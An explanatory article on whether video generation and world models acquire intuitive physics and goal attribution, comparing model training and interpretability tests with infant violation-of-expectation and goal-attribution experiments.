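# Do video generation models learn intuitive physics and models of agents' goals?

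## What are video generation models and world models, and what counts as understanding in them?

A video generation model produces video from a text description, a still image or a few earlier frames. A world model, in the broad sense, is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, sometimes in response to a given action. The two categories overlap, and researchers disagree about how much. Both learn mainly from very large collections of video, and developers don't program the laws of motion or a theory of human behaviour into them.

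Video generation models might learn some intuitive physics or some goal attribution during training. Intuitive physics is people's everyday expectations about objects, such as that they persist when hidden and do not pass through each other. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a tennis ball tossed into the air. People expect it to come down, and would be startled if it hovered or turned into an apple. Goal attribution means treating an agent's movements as aimed at an outcome and expecting its later actions to serve that outcome. For example, if a woman at her front door pats one coat pocket and then the other, an onlooker supposes that she wants to get in and expects her to try her bag next. The onlooker also expects her to stop searching if someone opens the door from inside, which the physics of hands and coats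 would not predict.

Video generators change every few months. On 1 December 2026, Arena (2026), a site that ranks AI models by people's votes, ranked Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash first among 51 text-to-video models. Leaving out older versions of the same systems, the next were Kuaishou's Kling 4.0, xAI's Grok Imagine Video 1.5, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, Alibaba's Wan 3.0 and Meta's Muse Video. MiniMax H3 was the highest-ranked open model. OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro and Google's Veo 3.1 scored more than 170 points below the leader. Voters pick the clips they like, and those clips may not obey physics.

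Companies market another group of systems as world models. Google DeepMind announced its latest on 27 October in *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026). It generates a scene in real time while a user moves through it and types in changes. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes a similar product. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a model that ties every image to a position in three-dimensional space. In November, NVIDIA (2026) released open models for interactive simulation in its Cosmos 3 family. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, is also called a world model, although it doesn't produce video.

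### How the models learn from video

The usual recipe for a generator is diffusion. Training starts by shrinking the problem. One network, the encoder, compresses each video into a much smaller array of numbers, and a partner network, the decoder, turns such arrays back into frames. The diffusion model works only on the compressed version. At each training step the computer takes a compressed video $z_0$, picks a noise level $k$ at random, and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$. In the notation of Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, the mixture is

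$$z_k = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_k}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_k}\,\epsilon$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_k$ falls towards zero as $k$ rises. At low levels the video is nearly intact; at the highest, almost nothing but noise remains. The network receives the mixture, the noise level and a condition $c$, such as a caption, and has to output the noise that went in. Its penalty is the squared error:

$$\left\| \epsilon_\theta(z_k, k, c) - \epsilon \right\|^2$$

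To make a new video, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to remove a little of it at each of many steps, and decodes the result.

That penalty has no term for balls or gravity, so if a network learns to track a ball, it does so because tracking the ball helped it separate video from noise.

VideoMAE, which later experiments often use for comparison, belongs to a different family of models, trained by masked reconstruction. Training hides patches of a video, and the network has to predict the missing pixels from the visible ones. Researchers usually want the encoder rather than the reconstructed video, because they can reuse its internal activity for other tasks, such as recognising what people in a video are doing. According to Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment*, the method's weakness is that every pixel counts equally. On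 a suburban street, fluttering leaves may cover more pixels than the traffic light, and a network that must predict pixels has to use some of its capacity on the leaves.

Latent prediction models predict an abstract encoding of a video rather than its pixels. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) cuts each video into blocks two frames deep and sixteen pixels square, and removes some of them. One encoder turns the remaining blocks into lists of numbers, and a second encodes the complete video. A third network, the predictor, takes the first encoder's output and markers for the positions of the missing blocks, and predicts the second encoder's output for those blocks. Training penalizes the absolute difference between the prediction and the second encoder's output, so both encoders can leave out details such as the location of each blade of grass.

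If both encoders were trained to reduce the prediction error, they could give every video the same encoding, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. To prevent this, Assran and colleagues never train the second encoder on the error, and instead set its weights to a slow-moving average of the first encoder's. They trained the system on 22 million samples, more than a million hours of video.

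The choice of method determines which tests researchers can run later. V-JEPA 2 predicts the future as an encoding and has no decoder to turn that encoding into pictures, but researchers can compare its explicit prediction with what happens next. A diffusion generator produces pictures but doesn't provide an explicit prediction of this kind.

### What an action adds, and the quarrel over the term

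All three methods can work from recordings alone. A model trained this way can continue a scene, but it has no input for specifying an action, such as moving a robot arm left, to see what would follow. Assran and colleagues added such an input by freezing the V-JEPA 2 encoder and training a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video, together with the arm's movements and positions. The predictor uses the earlier frames and the action to predict the encoding of the next frame. A robot can then compare the predicted results of candidate actions before taking one.

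Runway instead started with a video generator and made it action-conditioned. Its engineers first fine-tuned the generator on videos paired with timed scripts of actions, each assigned to a character or to the scene. The fine-tuned model still generated all the frames of a clip together, with early frames depending on later ones, so a user could not intervene partway through. The engineers then trained it further to produce frames in order and accept new instructions during generation.

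A model that takes actions as input does not need to represent why the agent acts. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind’s Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* quotes Google on an experiment in which a separate AI agent pursued tasks inside Genie 3, the predecessor of Genie 4: "Genie 3 is not aware of the agent's goal." The model computed what came next from the agent's actions. This does not settle whether such a model uses goals when it animates the other characters in a scene. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lists interactions among several independent agents as an open research problem, along with objects that fail to persist as a simulation continues.

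Researchers disagree about whether a plain video generator, with no action input, is a world model. OpenAI implied that it is in the title of its 2024 report on Sora, *Video generation models as world simulators*. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a generator as an implicit world model, which works out how the scene evolves, and a renderer, which turns the result into pictures. This is a plausible account of what a perfect generator would need, but applying it to existing networks assumes what is in dispute, because nobody built the two parts separately and researchers would have to find them inside the network.

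The sceptics have two main complaints, the first of which concerns actions. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and reward, "world model" has long had a fairly exact meaning. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines it as a learned model of how states change, coupled with a predictor of reward, that allows planning. A generator of photorealistic footage that doesn't model actions doesn't meet that standard, and the survey proposes calling it a generative world simulator instead. *Autonomous Video Generation for Self-Evolving World Models* (2026) takes a middle position. It argues that generators learn a partial and implicit world model, and that the decisive test is whether one can query them for the outcome of a given action.

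The other complaint is that video generators lack an explicit state, a compact running summary of the scene. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that world models in reinforcement learning typically have one, while video generators must keep a long stretch of past frames instead. One consequence is that it is hard to tell what caused an event in a generated video. An apple may fall because of the scene's dynamics or because the prompt said it would.

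The complaint about actions now looks weaker than the apple problem, because companies do convert video generators into models that take actions. It still has some force, since a converted model may have learned about consequences from the fine-tuning rather than from the video it was first trained on. The apple problem remains, and addressing it requires experiments more than definitions.

Some of the disagreement is only about what "world model" means. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) observes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its frames look and a reinforcement-learning researcher by whether it improves performance on a task, so both can report progress without having results they can compare. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use the term for something inside a network. They say a network contains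 a world model if some simple function of its internal activity yields a simplified description of the world behind the data. Their definition does not require actions, and good performance is not enough to meet it. For example, a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, but it would be odd to say that the table contains a model of the game. They add that a system sold as a world model need not contain one in their sense.

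### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and doesn't come out the other side. A researcher can use this scene to test a video model in four ways, and the results may not agree.

The most direct test is to look at what the model generates. The researcher supplies opening frames in which a ball rolls behind a screen, then lets the model continue the video. If the ball never emerges in sample after sample, the model is unreliable about hidden objects. Wu and colleagues call a video temporally coherent if neighbouring frames fit together, and world-consistent if at least one permissible course of events could have produced all of its frames. A video in which the ball never emerges can be temporally coherent, and it may even be world-consistent, since a brick behind the screen could have stopped the ball. A careful tester therefore shows the space behind the screen beforehand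 or has the screen drop at the end.

It is also hard to tell from a generated video why a model passed or failed a test. A ball may reappear when it should because the prompt mentioned it or because the training data contained many similar clips. If the ball disappears instead, the network's activity may still have encoded its position throughout, with the error arising only in the last stages of generating the image.

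Researchers can also give a model a video, rather than asking it to generate one, and measure its surprise. Psychologists devised this method, the violation-of-expectation test, for infants. The model receives two clips that are identical until a hidden ball should reappear, which it does in only one of them. The surprise score is the distance between the model's prediction and what the clip then shows. Quanta Magazine reports that V-JEPA's error rose when a ball failed to reappear. Such a result shows that the model's predictions are closer to the ordinary outcome, and nobody has to judge picture quality to obtain it.

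High prediction error does not show which regularity produced the prediction. The model could have learned that objects go on existing when hidden, or only that a moving blob turns up further along its line. Error can also be high merely because the scene is hard to predict, and in Quanta's article the neuroscientist Karl Friston criticizes V-JEPA for not computing how uncertain its prediction is. A low score is also ambiguous. V-JEPA 2 handles only a few seconds of video at a time, so if the ball stays hidden for longer, the error may stay low because the ball's entrance has dropped out of the model's input. The test does not carry over directly to diffusion generators, which offer no explicit prediction to compare, so *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) uses a score from a probe instead.

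A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal activity, without changing the model, to find out what information the activity contains. For the ball, the researcher runs many clips through the network, records its activity at a moment when the screen hides the ball, and labels each recording with the ball's true position. The researcher trains the probe to predict position from activity on some of the clips, then tests it on the rest. If it succeeds on those, the activity contains information about the position of an object that is hidden in the current frame.

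Li and colleagues explain why the probe has to be simple, usually no more than a weighted sum of the activity. A powerful probe could compute the position itself, so its success would be weak evidence that the network had encoded it. They also ask for a check that the same sort of probe fails on the raw input. In the ball example, if the ball is bright and the background is plain and dark, a weighted sum of pixels gives the ball's position in any frame where it is visible, and two such frames give its speed. If the ball also rolls steadily, a simple probe on the earlier frames can extrapolate to the hidden position without the network. Cluttered scenes and balls that change speed make for a better test.

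Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the layers where a probe could read physical information differed from the layers that influenced the result.

To find out whether the network uses a pattern of activity, the researcher has to alter the activity and see what changes. Suppose a probe has found the pattern that goes with "the ball is further right". The researcher adds a little of that pattern while the ball is behind the screen. If the generated ball then comes out sooner and the rest of the scene stays the same, the network was using the pattern to place the ball. If nothing happens, the probe may have found a by-product that the network doesn't use. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) alters VideoMAE's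 activity in this way while it processes a video, without changing its weights.

Cruder interventions support weaker conclusions. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* adds noise to one block of a diffusion model at a time during generation. If a ball disappears, the block may have been tracking it, or may only have been needed to draw anything round. The paper measures the damage with its own plausibility probes, so any errors in the probes also affect the result. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), which probes and perturbs video encoders, states that its methods establish coarse causal influence and not the complete mechanism. Such experiments can show which layers matter for a result without showing what those layers compute.

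## How do psychologists test what infants expect of objects?

Infants can't say what they expect, and for much of their first year they are poor at showing it with their hands. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, whose theory dominated the field for most of the twentieth century, nevertheless judged their expectations by their actions. If someone covers an attractive toy with a cloth, a baby under about nine months doesn't lift the cloth, even though it can lift cloths and grasp toys. Piaget concluded that young infants lack object permanence, the belief that objects continue to exist when out of sight. He thought infants acquire this belief as they learn to coordinate their actions.

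Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, pursued another explanation, that a baby might know the toy is under the cloth but be unable to get it. Recovering the toy takes two actions in sequence, and Piaget's own observations suggest that infants only begin to combine actions in this way at about nine months. To test this explanation, the researchers needed a task in which the infant only has to look.

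### The drawbridge experiments

Psychologists use a test that relies on habituation. Infants look at a repeated event for less and less time, and usually look longer again when something new happens.

Each infant sat on a parent's lap in front of a small stage. A wooden screen, hinged to the floor, swung up and over through 180 degrees and back again, like a drawbridge. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds, and the experimenters repeated the event until looking time over three trials in a row had fallen to half of what it was on the first three. This took about seven trials on average. (Some later studies use familiarisation instead, which means a fixed number of trials for every infant.)

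The experimenters then placed a yellow box behind the screen, which hid the box as it rose. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the box, after rotating 120 degrees, and swung back. In the impossible event, it rotated the full 180 degrees, as if the box were gone, then swung back to reveal the box where it had been before. A one-way mirror and a second stage with no box created this illusion. Infants saw the two events in alternation, three times each, and about half saw the impossible event first. The observers who timed the infants' looking could not see the stage.

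The infants had already seen the full rotation many times, so an infant who didn't take the hidden box into account should have looked longer at the new, shorter rotation. An infant who remembered the box and expected it to block the screen should have looked longer at the full rotation, which was impossible with the box in the way. The 21 infants, with a mean age of 5 months and 12 days, looked reliably longer at the full rotation.

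To check whether infants simply enjoy watching a full rotation more, Baillargeon and colleagues tested another 22 infants with the box off to one side, where it could not obstruct the screen. These infants had no overall preference, although those who saw the full rotation first did look longer at it on the first pair of trials.

Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the test with younger infants. Twelve infants of about four and a half months looked at the impossible event for 29.2 seconds on average and at the possible one for 17.7. Another twelve saw the same screen movements with no box and looked for 15.1 and 16.2 seconds respectively. The test showed no overall effect among 40 infants aged between three and a half and four months, half of them tested with the box. Baillargeon then divided these infants by how quickly they had habituated.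 Of those tested with the box, the nine fast habituators looked for 23.8 seconds at the impossible event and 14.7 at the possible one, while the eleven slow ones showed no reliable difference.

Dividing the infants after seeing the data gives only weak evidence, so Baillargeon repeated the experiment with 24 new infants and a Mr Potato Head toy in place of the box. The fast habituators again showed a difference in looking time (22.0 seconds against 14.2), and the slow ones again showed no reliable difference.

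Baillargeon inferred from such results that infants expect both that the hidden object is still there and that one solid thing can't pass through another. An infant who lacked either expectation would have no reason to find the full rotation odd. A positive result is therefore evidence for both, but researchers can't tell from a negative result which one is missing.

### Which expectations appear at which age

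Researchers soon built other impossible events. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe a test of solidity in which a screen hides a ball moving towards a wall, then lifts to show the ball either against the near side of the wall or beyond it. Infants look longer when the ball is beyond the wall. Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) tested continuity in *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy*, using two screens with a gap between them. Four-month-olds watched a rod pass behind both screens without appearing in the gap. When the screens came down, the infants looked longer at one rod than at two, which suggests that they had worked out that there were two.

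The ages below come from *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024), an overview and defence of the method. Each is the approximate age by which infants have looked longer at a violation in at least one version of the test.

| Expectation | Age in months |
|---|---|
| An object can't get from behind one screen to behind another without crossing the gap | 2½ |
| A rolling object can't pass through an obstacle | 2½ |
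| A tall object can't disappear behind a shorter screen | 3½ |
| A box falls if a hand lets go of it in midair | 4½ |
| An object is stable if at least half of its base is on a support | 6½ |
| A tall object can't disappear inside a shorter container | 7½ |
| An object can't change its pattern while hidden | 7½ |
| A small cylinder rolling into a toy pushes it less far than a bigger one | 11 |
| An object can't change its colour while hidden | 11½ |

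The box in midair is the simplest test of gravity, and later tests of support refine it. Infants' expectations develop piecemeal. Infants who understand height behind a screen take another four months to apply it to containers, and they don't apply it to tubes until about 14 months. Margoni and colleagues attribute this to what infants encode. A six-month-old may well know that objects keep their height, but a change in height won't surprise it if it hasn't yet learned to register height when something goes into a container.

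Infants also have some incorrect expectations. At seven and a half months, they look longer when a box stays balanced on a narrow support under the middle third of its base, even though this is physically possible. Because of results like this, researchers began to call events "expected" and "unexpected" instead of "possible" and "impossible".

### Where the expectations come from

Infants seem to have object permanence months before they can coordinate their actions, which is a problem for Piaget's account. Elizabeth Spelke, a co-author of the first drawbridge study, proposed that they are born with it. As Baillargeon describes the hypothesis, infants are born conceiving of objects as bounded things that hold together and that exist and move continuously. This idea became part of a wider theory of core knowledge, according to which infants have early, specialised knowledge of a few domains.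 *Expectancy violations promote learning in young children* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2017) lists objects, quantities and social agents, and notes that such knowledge is sometimes observable in newborns.

Baillargeon raised another possibility besides Spelke's, that infants might be born with a learning mechanism that arrives at object permanence after a few observations, for example of their own hands passing in front of things. The drawbridge results are compatible with both possibilities and rule out only explanations that rely on abilities that develop after the third month. The long sequence in the table suggests that infants learn a good deal, but they could be building on an innate core. Margoni and colleagues concede that looking-time results typically reveal little about how infants acquired an expectation.

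### What else could make infants look longer

All of this assumes that longer looking reflects a violated expectation. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, argued that infants in the drawbridge experiment looked longer at an event because it was familiar. Infants often go back to something familiar if they haven't finished taking it in. In one study that Margoni and colleagues cite, infants of three and a half months preferred a familiar object after 10 seconds' exposure to it, but a new one after 30 seconds' exposure.

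Bogartz and colleagues put the problem into a simple model. Looking time starts from a general level $L$. If the screen's rotation differs from the one in habituation, add $C_S$; if it is the same, subtract $C_S$. Do likewise with $C_B$ for the presence of the box. Then add $P$ if the event is impossible and subtract it if the event is possible. After habituation to a full rotation with no box, the predictions are

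$$\text{impossible: } L - C_S + C_B + P \qquad \text{possible: } L + C_S + C_B - P$$

and the difference between them is $2(P - C_S)$. Surprise at the impossible makes $P$ positive and produces the result that Baillargeon and colleagues found. But an infant with no idea of what is possible, for whom $P$ is zero, produces the same result if $C_S$ is negative, which means that the infant prefers the familiar rotation.

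To separate the two, Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants, twelve to each of three events, and showed all of them the same four test events. After habituation to the short rotation with the box, the difference becomes $2(P + C_S)$, so a preference for the familiar now favours the possible event. The researchers concluded that novelty and familiarity determined looking time and that impossibility did not. In a second experiment, with 52 infants, those who had fewer familiarisation trials were more likely to prefer the familiar rotation, as this account predicts.

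The defenders' best answer is the control without a box. If $P$ is zero, the difference in looking time should be $-2C_S$ with or without a box. Baillargeon's four-and-a-half-month-olds looked 11.5 seconds longer at the full rotation with the box and about a second less without it. A critic would have to suppose that the box changed how much infants liked the familiar movement. Margoni and colleagues add that a preference for the familiar should have been stronger in slow habituators, but the effect at three and a half months appeared in the fast ones, who had presumably finished taking in the rotation. The null result of Bogartz and colleagues came from small groups of twelve, and Margoni and colleagues warn in general that infants who see more than two different test events can get confused.

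The drawbridge experiment is probably not the best evidence for either side. Some tests have no habituation phase, so nothing in the experiment has become familiar to the infants. In one of these, infants looked longer when a box released in midair failed to fall, but the effect disappeared when a hand placed the box in the same spot and kept hold of it.

Another critic, Marshall Haith, argued that infants who see something odd may feel only a vague unease, without grasping what is wrong. Margoni and colleagues reply with experiments in which the odd event stays the same but infants' reactions to it change. Infants of five and a half months looked longer when a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen without appearing in the screen's high window. They did not look longer if they had first seen two such rabbits standing beside the screen. A second rabbit could explain the event, but an explanation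 would not remove a vague unease. Haith also complained that critics can think of dozens more low-level explanations for every one that a control rules out. Margoni and colleagues partly accept this but say that few of those explanations are plausible accounts of how infants process events.

### The evidence in bulk

Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. They measured how much longer infants looked at an unexpected event than at an expected one, and how much longer the same infants looked at an expected but visually new event than at the last habituation or familiarisation trial. Infants looked about 25 per cent longer at the unexpected events, a difference of roughly two seconds, or 0.29 standard deviations. The effect of visual novelty was about as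 large, at 0.24 standard deviations.

The same factors did not predict infants' reactions to visual novelty and to unexpected events, which suggests that infants don't look longer at unexpected events just because they are visually novel. Infants who habituated faster reacted more strongly to visual novelty than slower infants did, but no more strongly to unexpected events. The effect of unexpectedness was also about the same size whether or not the expected event was the more novel of the pair, which is hard to reconcile with familiarity as the general explanation.

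One test for publication bias found signs of it in the results for unexpected events, and another found none. The more severe correction reduced the effect to 0.17, which is still reliably above zero. The analysis included only papers that supplied looking times for all three kinds of trial, which excluded several that reported preferences for the familiar or expected event. Most of the included studies concerned agents, and none were drawbridge experiments. Kunin and colleagues found no evidence that the effect differed between objects and agents, but the pooled result is better evidence for the method than for any one entry in the table of ages.

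Some newer experiments on hidden objects are less encouraging. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation*, found that six-month-olds looked longer both at an obviously new object and at an object that someone had secretly switched for another, so looking time didn't distinguish the two cases, although how often the infants looked towards other people did. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* (2020) measured the size of infants' pupils when an object failed to reappear. The 10-month-olds showed no sign of having kept the object in mind, even though they were well past the age at which infants pass the drawbridge test.

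Margoni and colleagues offer many reasons why infants who have an expectation may still fail a test, including too few or too many introductory trials, a scene that moves too fast, tiredness, and stress. All are plausible, but together they could explain almost any null result, so they are convincing only when tested. Researchers have sometimes tested them. In one case, infants of six and a half months failed to notice that a ball had gone into a container too narrow for it, apparently because a run of similar trials had made them less attentive, and they succeeded once the experimenters changed those trials. Paulus (2022) has nonetheless argued that researchers should give up the method, while Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it as an important tool.

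### Controls that a sound test needs

The expected and unexpected events should look as alike as possible, as they did in the pupil study. An occluder opened to reveal either an object or an empty space, and each outcome was expected on some trials and unexpected on others, depending on what had been there before. Because the final pictures were the same in both cases, brightness or clutter could not explain a difference in infants' responses.

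When the events have to look different, as with long and short rotations of a screen, a second condition should keep that difference but remove the violation, as taking away the box does. It also helps to change what an event means without changing how it looks, as the extra rabbit does. In another test of this kind, six-month-olds looked longer when a box vanished from behind a screen if they knew the box was inert, but not if they had seen it move by itself and it could have slipped behind a second screen.

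Experiments need a separate control for familiarity. With a video model, familiarity can come from training as well as from the experiment. The training data may include thousands of clips like the possible event and none like the impossible one, so a higher surprise score for the impossible event could reflect only its rarity.

Scores from different tests are also hard to compare. Margoni and colleagues point out that the method gives only a yes-or-no answer. If infants' extra looking lasts twice as long for one violation as for another, they were not necessarily twice as surprised. The difference may come from the number of trials or the complexity of the scene.

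## How do psychologists test whether infants attribute goals?

Infants' expectations about agents are harder to test in one respect than their expectations about objects. With objects, experimenters can compare a ball that passes through a wall, which violates a physical regularity, with a ball that stops. But a person can reach for any toy on a table without violating a physical regularity, so experimenters first give infants evidence of the agent's goal. They then change the scene so that the same goal requires a different movement. Infants who registered only the movement should expect to see it again, whereas infants who registered the goal should expect the movement to change.

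### Reaching for one of two toys

The psychologist Amanda Woodward published the classic experiment of this kind in 1998. Infants watched an actor reach for and grasp one of two toys side by side on a small stage, for example a bear on the left, with a ball on the right. After the infants had habituated, Woodward swapped the toys' positions. In one test event, the actor reached to the left again, where the ball now was. In the other, she reached to the right, which the infants had not seen her do, and grasped the bear.

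Woo (2023) recounts in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* that both 6- and 9-month-olds looked longer when the actor reached to the old place for the new toy. Five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker pattern. Woodward also replaced the actor's arm with an inanimate object of about the same size that touched the toy in the same way, and 9-month-olds no longer looked longer at the change of toy. Six-month-olds also didn't look longer at this change when the object had digits and grasped the toy. The infants' reaction therefore depended on seeing a person act, not just on seeing something move up to a toy and touch it.

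A later variant of the experiment makes it less likely that infants merely associate hands with the objects they hold and take less interest in rods. Luo and Baillargeon (2005) familiarised infants of five and a half months with an agent that approached the only object on the stage, then added a second object for the test. The infants did not look longer when the agent went to the new object. If they had simply associated the agent with the first object, they should have looked longer, because they had seen the agent approach that object every time. But an agent with nothing else to approach gives no evidence of a preference, so infants who attribute preferences would have little reason to expect it to choose the first object again.

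### Taking the shortest available route

Woodward's experiment tests whether infants connect an agent with an outcome, but not whether they expect the agent to reach that outcome in a sensible way. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) tested this with animated circles. Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle approach a block, jump over it and come to rest against a large circle on the other side. After habituation, the block disappeared, and the small circle either made the same jump or travelled straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had never seen the small circle take the straight path.

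As with the drawbridge, infants looked longer at the more familiar movement, which could have reflected a preference for the familiar. To control for this, a second group of infants habituated to the same jump with the block placed where it obstructed nothing. These infants did not look longer at the jump in the test, although they had seen it as often as the first group had. For them, jumping had never been the efficient way to reach the large circle.

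The researchers concluded that 12-month-olds can identify an agent's goal and judge whether its action is a rational way to achieve it. Three years later, *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), from the same research group, reported this ability in nine-month-olds. Other laboratories have used people instead of circles. According to Liu (2021), many of these studies found that infants expect agents to move around an obstacle if there is one and go directly to their goals if there isn't. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a set of tests for neural networks, includes versions of both the detour experiment and Woodward's.

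### How much an agent wants something

The effort an agent makes to reach a goal is also evidence of its preferences. Someone who would walk across town for one loaf of bread but only across the street for another probably likes the first more. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested whether 80 ten-month-olds make this inference.

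In the first experiment, whenever a cartoon circle began to approach one of two other characters, a square and a triangle, a barrier fell in its way. The circle looked up at the barrier, then either made a pleased noise and jumped over it or made a neutral noise and went back. It jumped a low barrier but not a medium one to reach the square, and a medium barrier but not a high one to reach the triangle. In the test, the circle stood on level ground halfway between the other two and went to one of them.

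If the circle jumps only when a goal is worth the effort, then the square is worth a low jump but not a medium one, and the triangle is worth a medium jump. The circle should therefore choose the triangle over the square. Infants looked longer when it chose the square instead.

A higher jump is also longer and faster, so infants might have responded to distance or speed. Liu and colleagues controlled for both in a second experiment, using ramps of different steepness. But the circle still had to climb higher for the triangle, and infants know something about slopes and gravity well before ten months. In a third experiment, the circle jumped across gaps in the floor. All the jumps had the same height and duration, and the infants had first seen a ball fall into each gap and shatter.

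| Obstacle | Infants | Mean looking time when the agent chose the less valued target | Mean looking time when it chose the more valued target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

Across the three experiments, the effect was about 0.42 standard deviations. The researchers did not predict its direction before the barrier experiment, but they did before the other two, and they preregistered the experiment with gaps.

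The design removes the most obvious associations. The circle went to each target equally often, refused each equally often, and made the same noises about both, so an infant who counted approaches would have had no reason to expect one choice over the other. How infants understand cost is less clear. They may think of it as effort that the agent feels, or as physical work, which would be part of their intuitive physics. Liu and colleagues also leave open whether infants weigh costs that involve no force, such as danger or the mental effort of planning.

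### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum turned this kind of reasoning into a mathematical model in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). In their model, an observer assumes that agents plan more or less rationally, and works backwards from an agent's actions to the goal that would make those actions a sensible plan. Bayes' theorem gives the rule:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

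The last term is the prior, which is how probable the observer thought the goal was before the agent moved. The term before it is the likelihood, or how probable the actions would be if the agent had that goal. To calculate the likelihood, the observer needs a model of planning, and a common choice is

$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal}) \propto e^{-\beta \times \text{cost}}$$

Here the effort of an action includes the effort of finishing the journey afterwards by the easiest route. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks low-effort actions. If $\beta$ is zero, the agent moves at random, and if $\beta$ is very large, it almost always takes the action that requires the least effort.

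Suppose an agent stands on a straight track, four steps from object A on its left and four steps from object B on its right. It can step left or right. If its goal is A, going left costs four steps in total, one now and three more to come. Going right costs six, because the agent takes one step away and then needs five to get back to A. With $\beta = 1$, the probability that an agent with goal A steps left is

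$$\frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-4}+e^{-6}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

An agent with goal B would step left with probability 0.12, by the same calculation. If the observer starts with even priors and sees one step to the left, the probability of goal A becomes

$$\frac{0.88 \times 0.5}{0.88 \times 0.5 + 0.12 \times 0.5} \approx 0.88$$

A second step to the left again costs two steps less for an agent heading to A than a step to the right would, so the same likelihoods apply a second time:

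$$\frac{0.88^2}{0.88^2 + 0.12^2} \approx 0.98$$

After two steps, the observer is nearly certain that the goal is A, although the agent is only halfway there. This conclusion also depends on the observer's prior and on how erratic the observer thinks the agent is. An observer who gave goal A a prior of only 0.1 would assign it a probability of about 0.45 after one step and 0.86 after two. An observer with even priors who thought the agent more erratic, with $\beta = 0.5$, would reach only 0.73 after the first step.

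The same formula applies to the detour experiment. When a block is in the way, jumping over it is the route to the large circle that takes the least effort. Suppose that once the block is gone, going straight takes four units of effort and jumping takes six. An agent with the same goal then jumps with a probability of only 0.12, so an observer who reasons this way should be surprised by a jump. The formula also explains why infants might learn little from an agent with only one object to approach. The agent may well act the same way whether it prefers that object or would prefer an absent one. In that case the likelihoods are equal, and the observer's belief about the agent's preference doesn't change.

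Liu and colleagues add rewards to the calculation. In their version an agent tries to maximise utility, $U = R - C$, where $R$ is the reward of a goal and $C$ is the cost of the action that achieves it. They illustrate this with an agent that can go to a square, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 2, or to a triangle, with a reward of 5 and a cost of 3. The utilities are −1 and 2, so it will probably go to the triangle even though the trip is harder. The observer runs the calculation in the other direction and infers both quantities from what the agent does:

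$$P(R, C \mid A) \propto P(A \mid C, R) \times P(R, C)$$

The evidence that people reason like this is stronger for adults. In three experiments, Baker and colleagues showed people animated agents moving in simple mazes and compared their judgements of the agents' goals with the predictions of several models, which made different assumptions about what goals an agent might have. They found quantitative evidence that people's inferences were approximately rational. For infants, Liu and colleagues fitted their model to their own results and to several earlier ones. Simpler models, which used only effort, only rewards or particular visual cues, could not explain all of the findings. This supports the full model, but infants provide only a looking time for each event, and a few differences in looking time test a model much less strictly than adults' judgements of many different paths do.

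### Helpers and hinderers

If infants can tell that a character is trying to get somewhere, they might also judge other characters by whether they help or hinder it. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed infants a wooden figure with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed the figure up from below, and another pushed it back down. An experimenter then let each infant choose between the two characters. Fourteen of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

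To prefer the helper because it helped, an infant has to infer that the climber wanted to reach the top, since pushing the climber up is otherwise much like pushing it down. Infants' preference for the helper therefore became well known as evidence of both early goal attribution and early moral evaluation, but later attempts to replicate it had mixed results.

ManyBabies, a consortium of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together, reported a much larger attempt in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). Thirty-seven laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, and 567 of them supplied usable data. In the social condition, 49.3 per cent chose the helper. In a control condition, the characters pushed an inanimate object, and 55.9 per cent of infants chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance, and the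 two figures did not differ reliably from each other.

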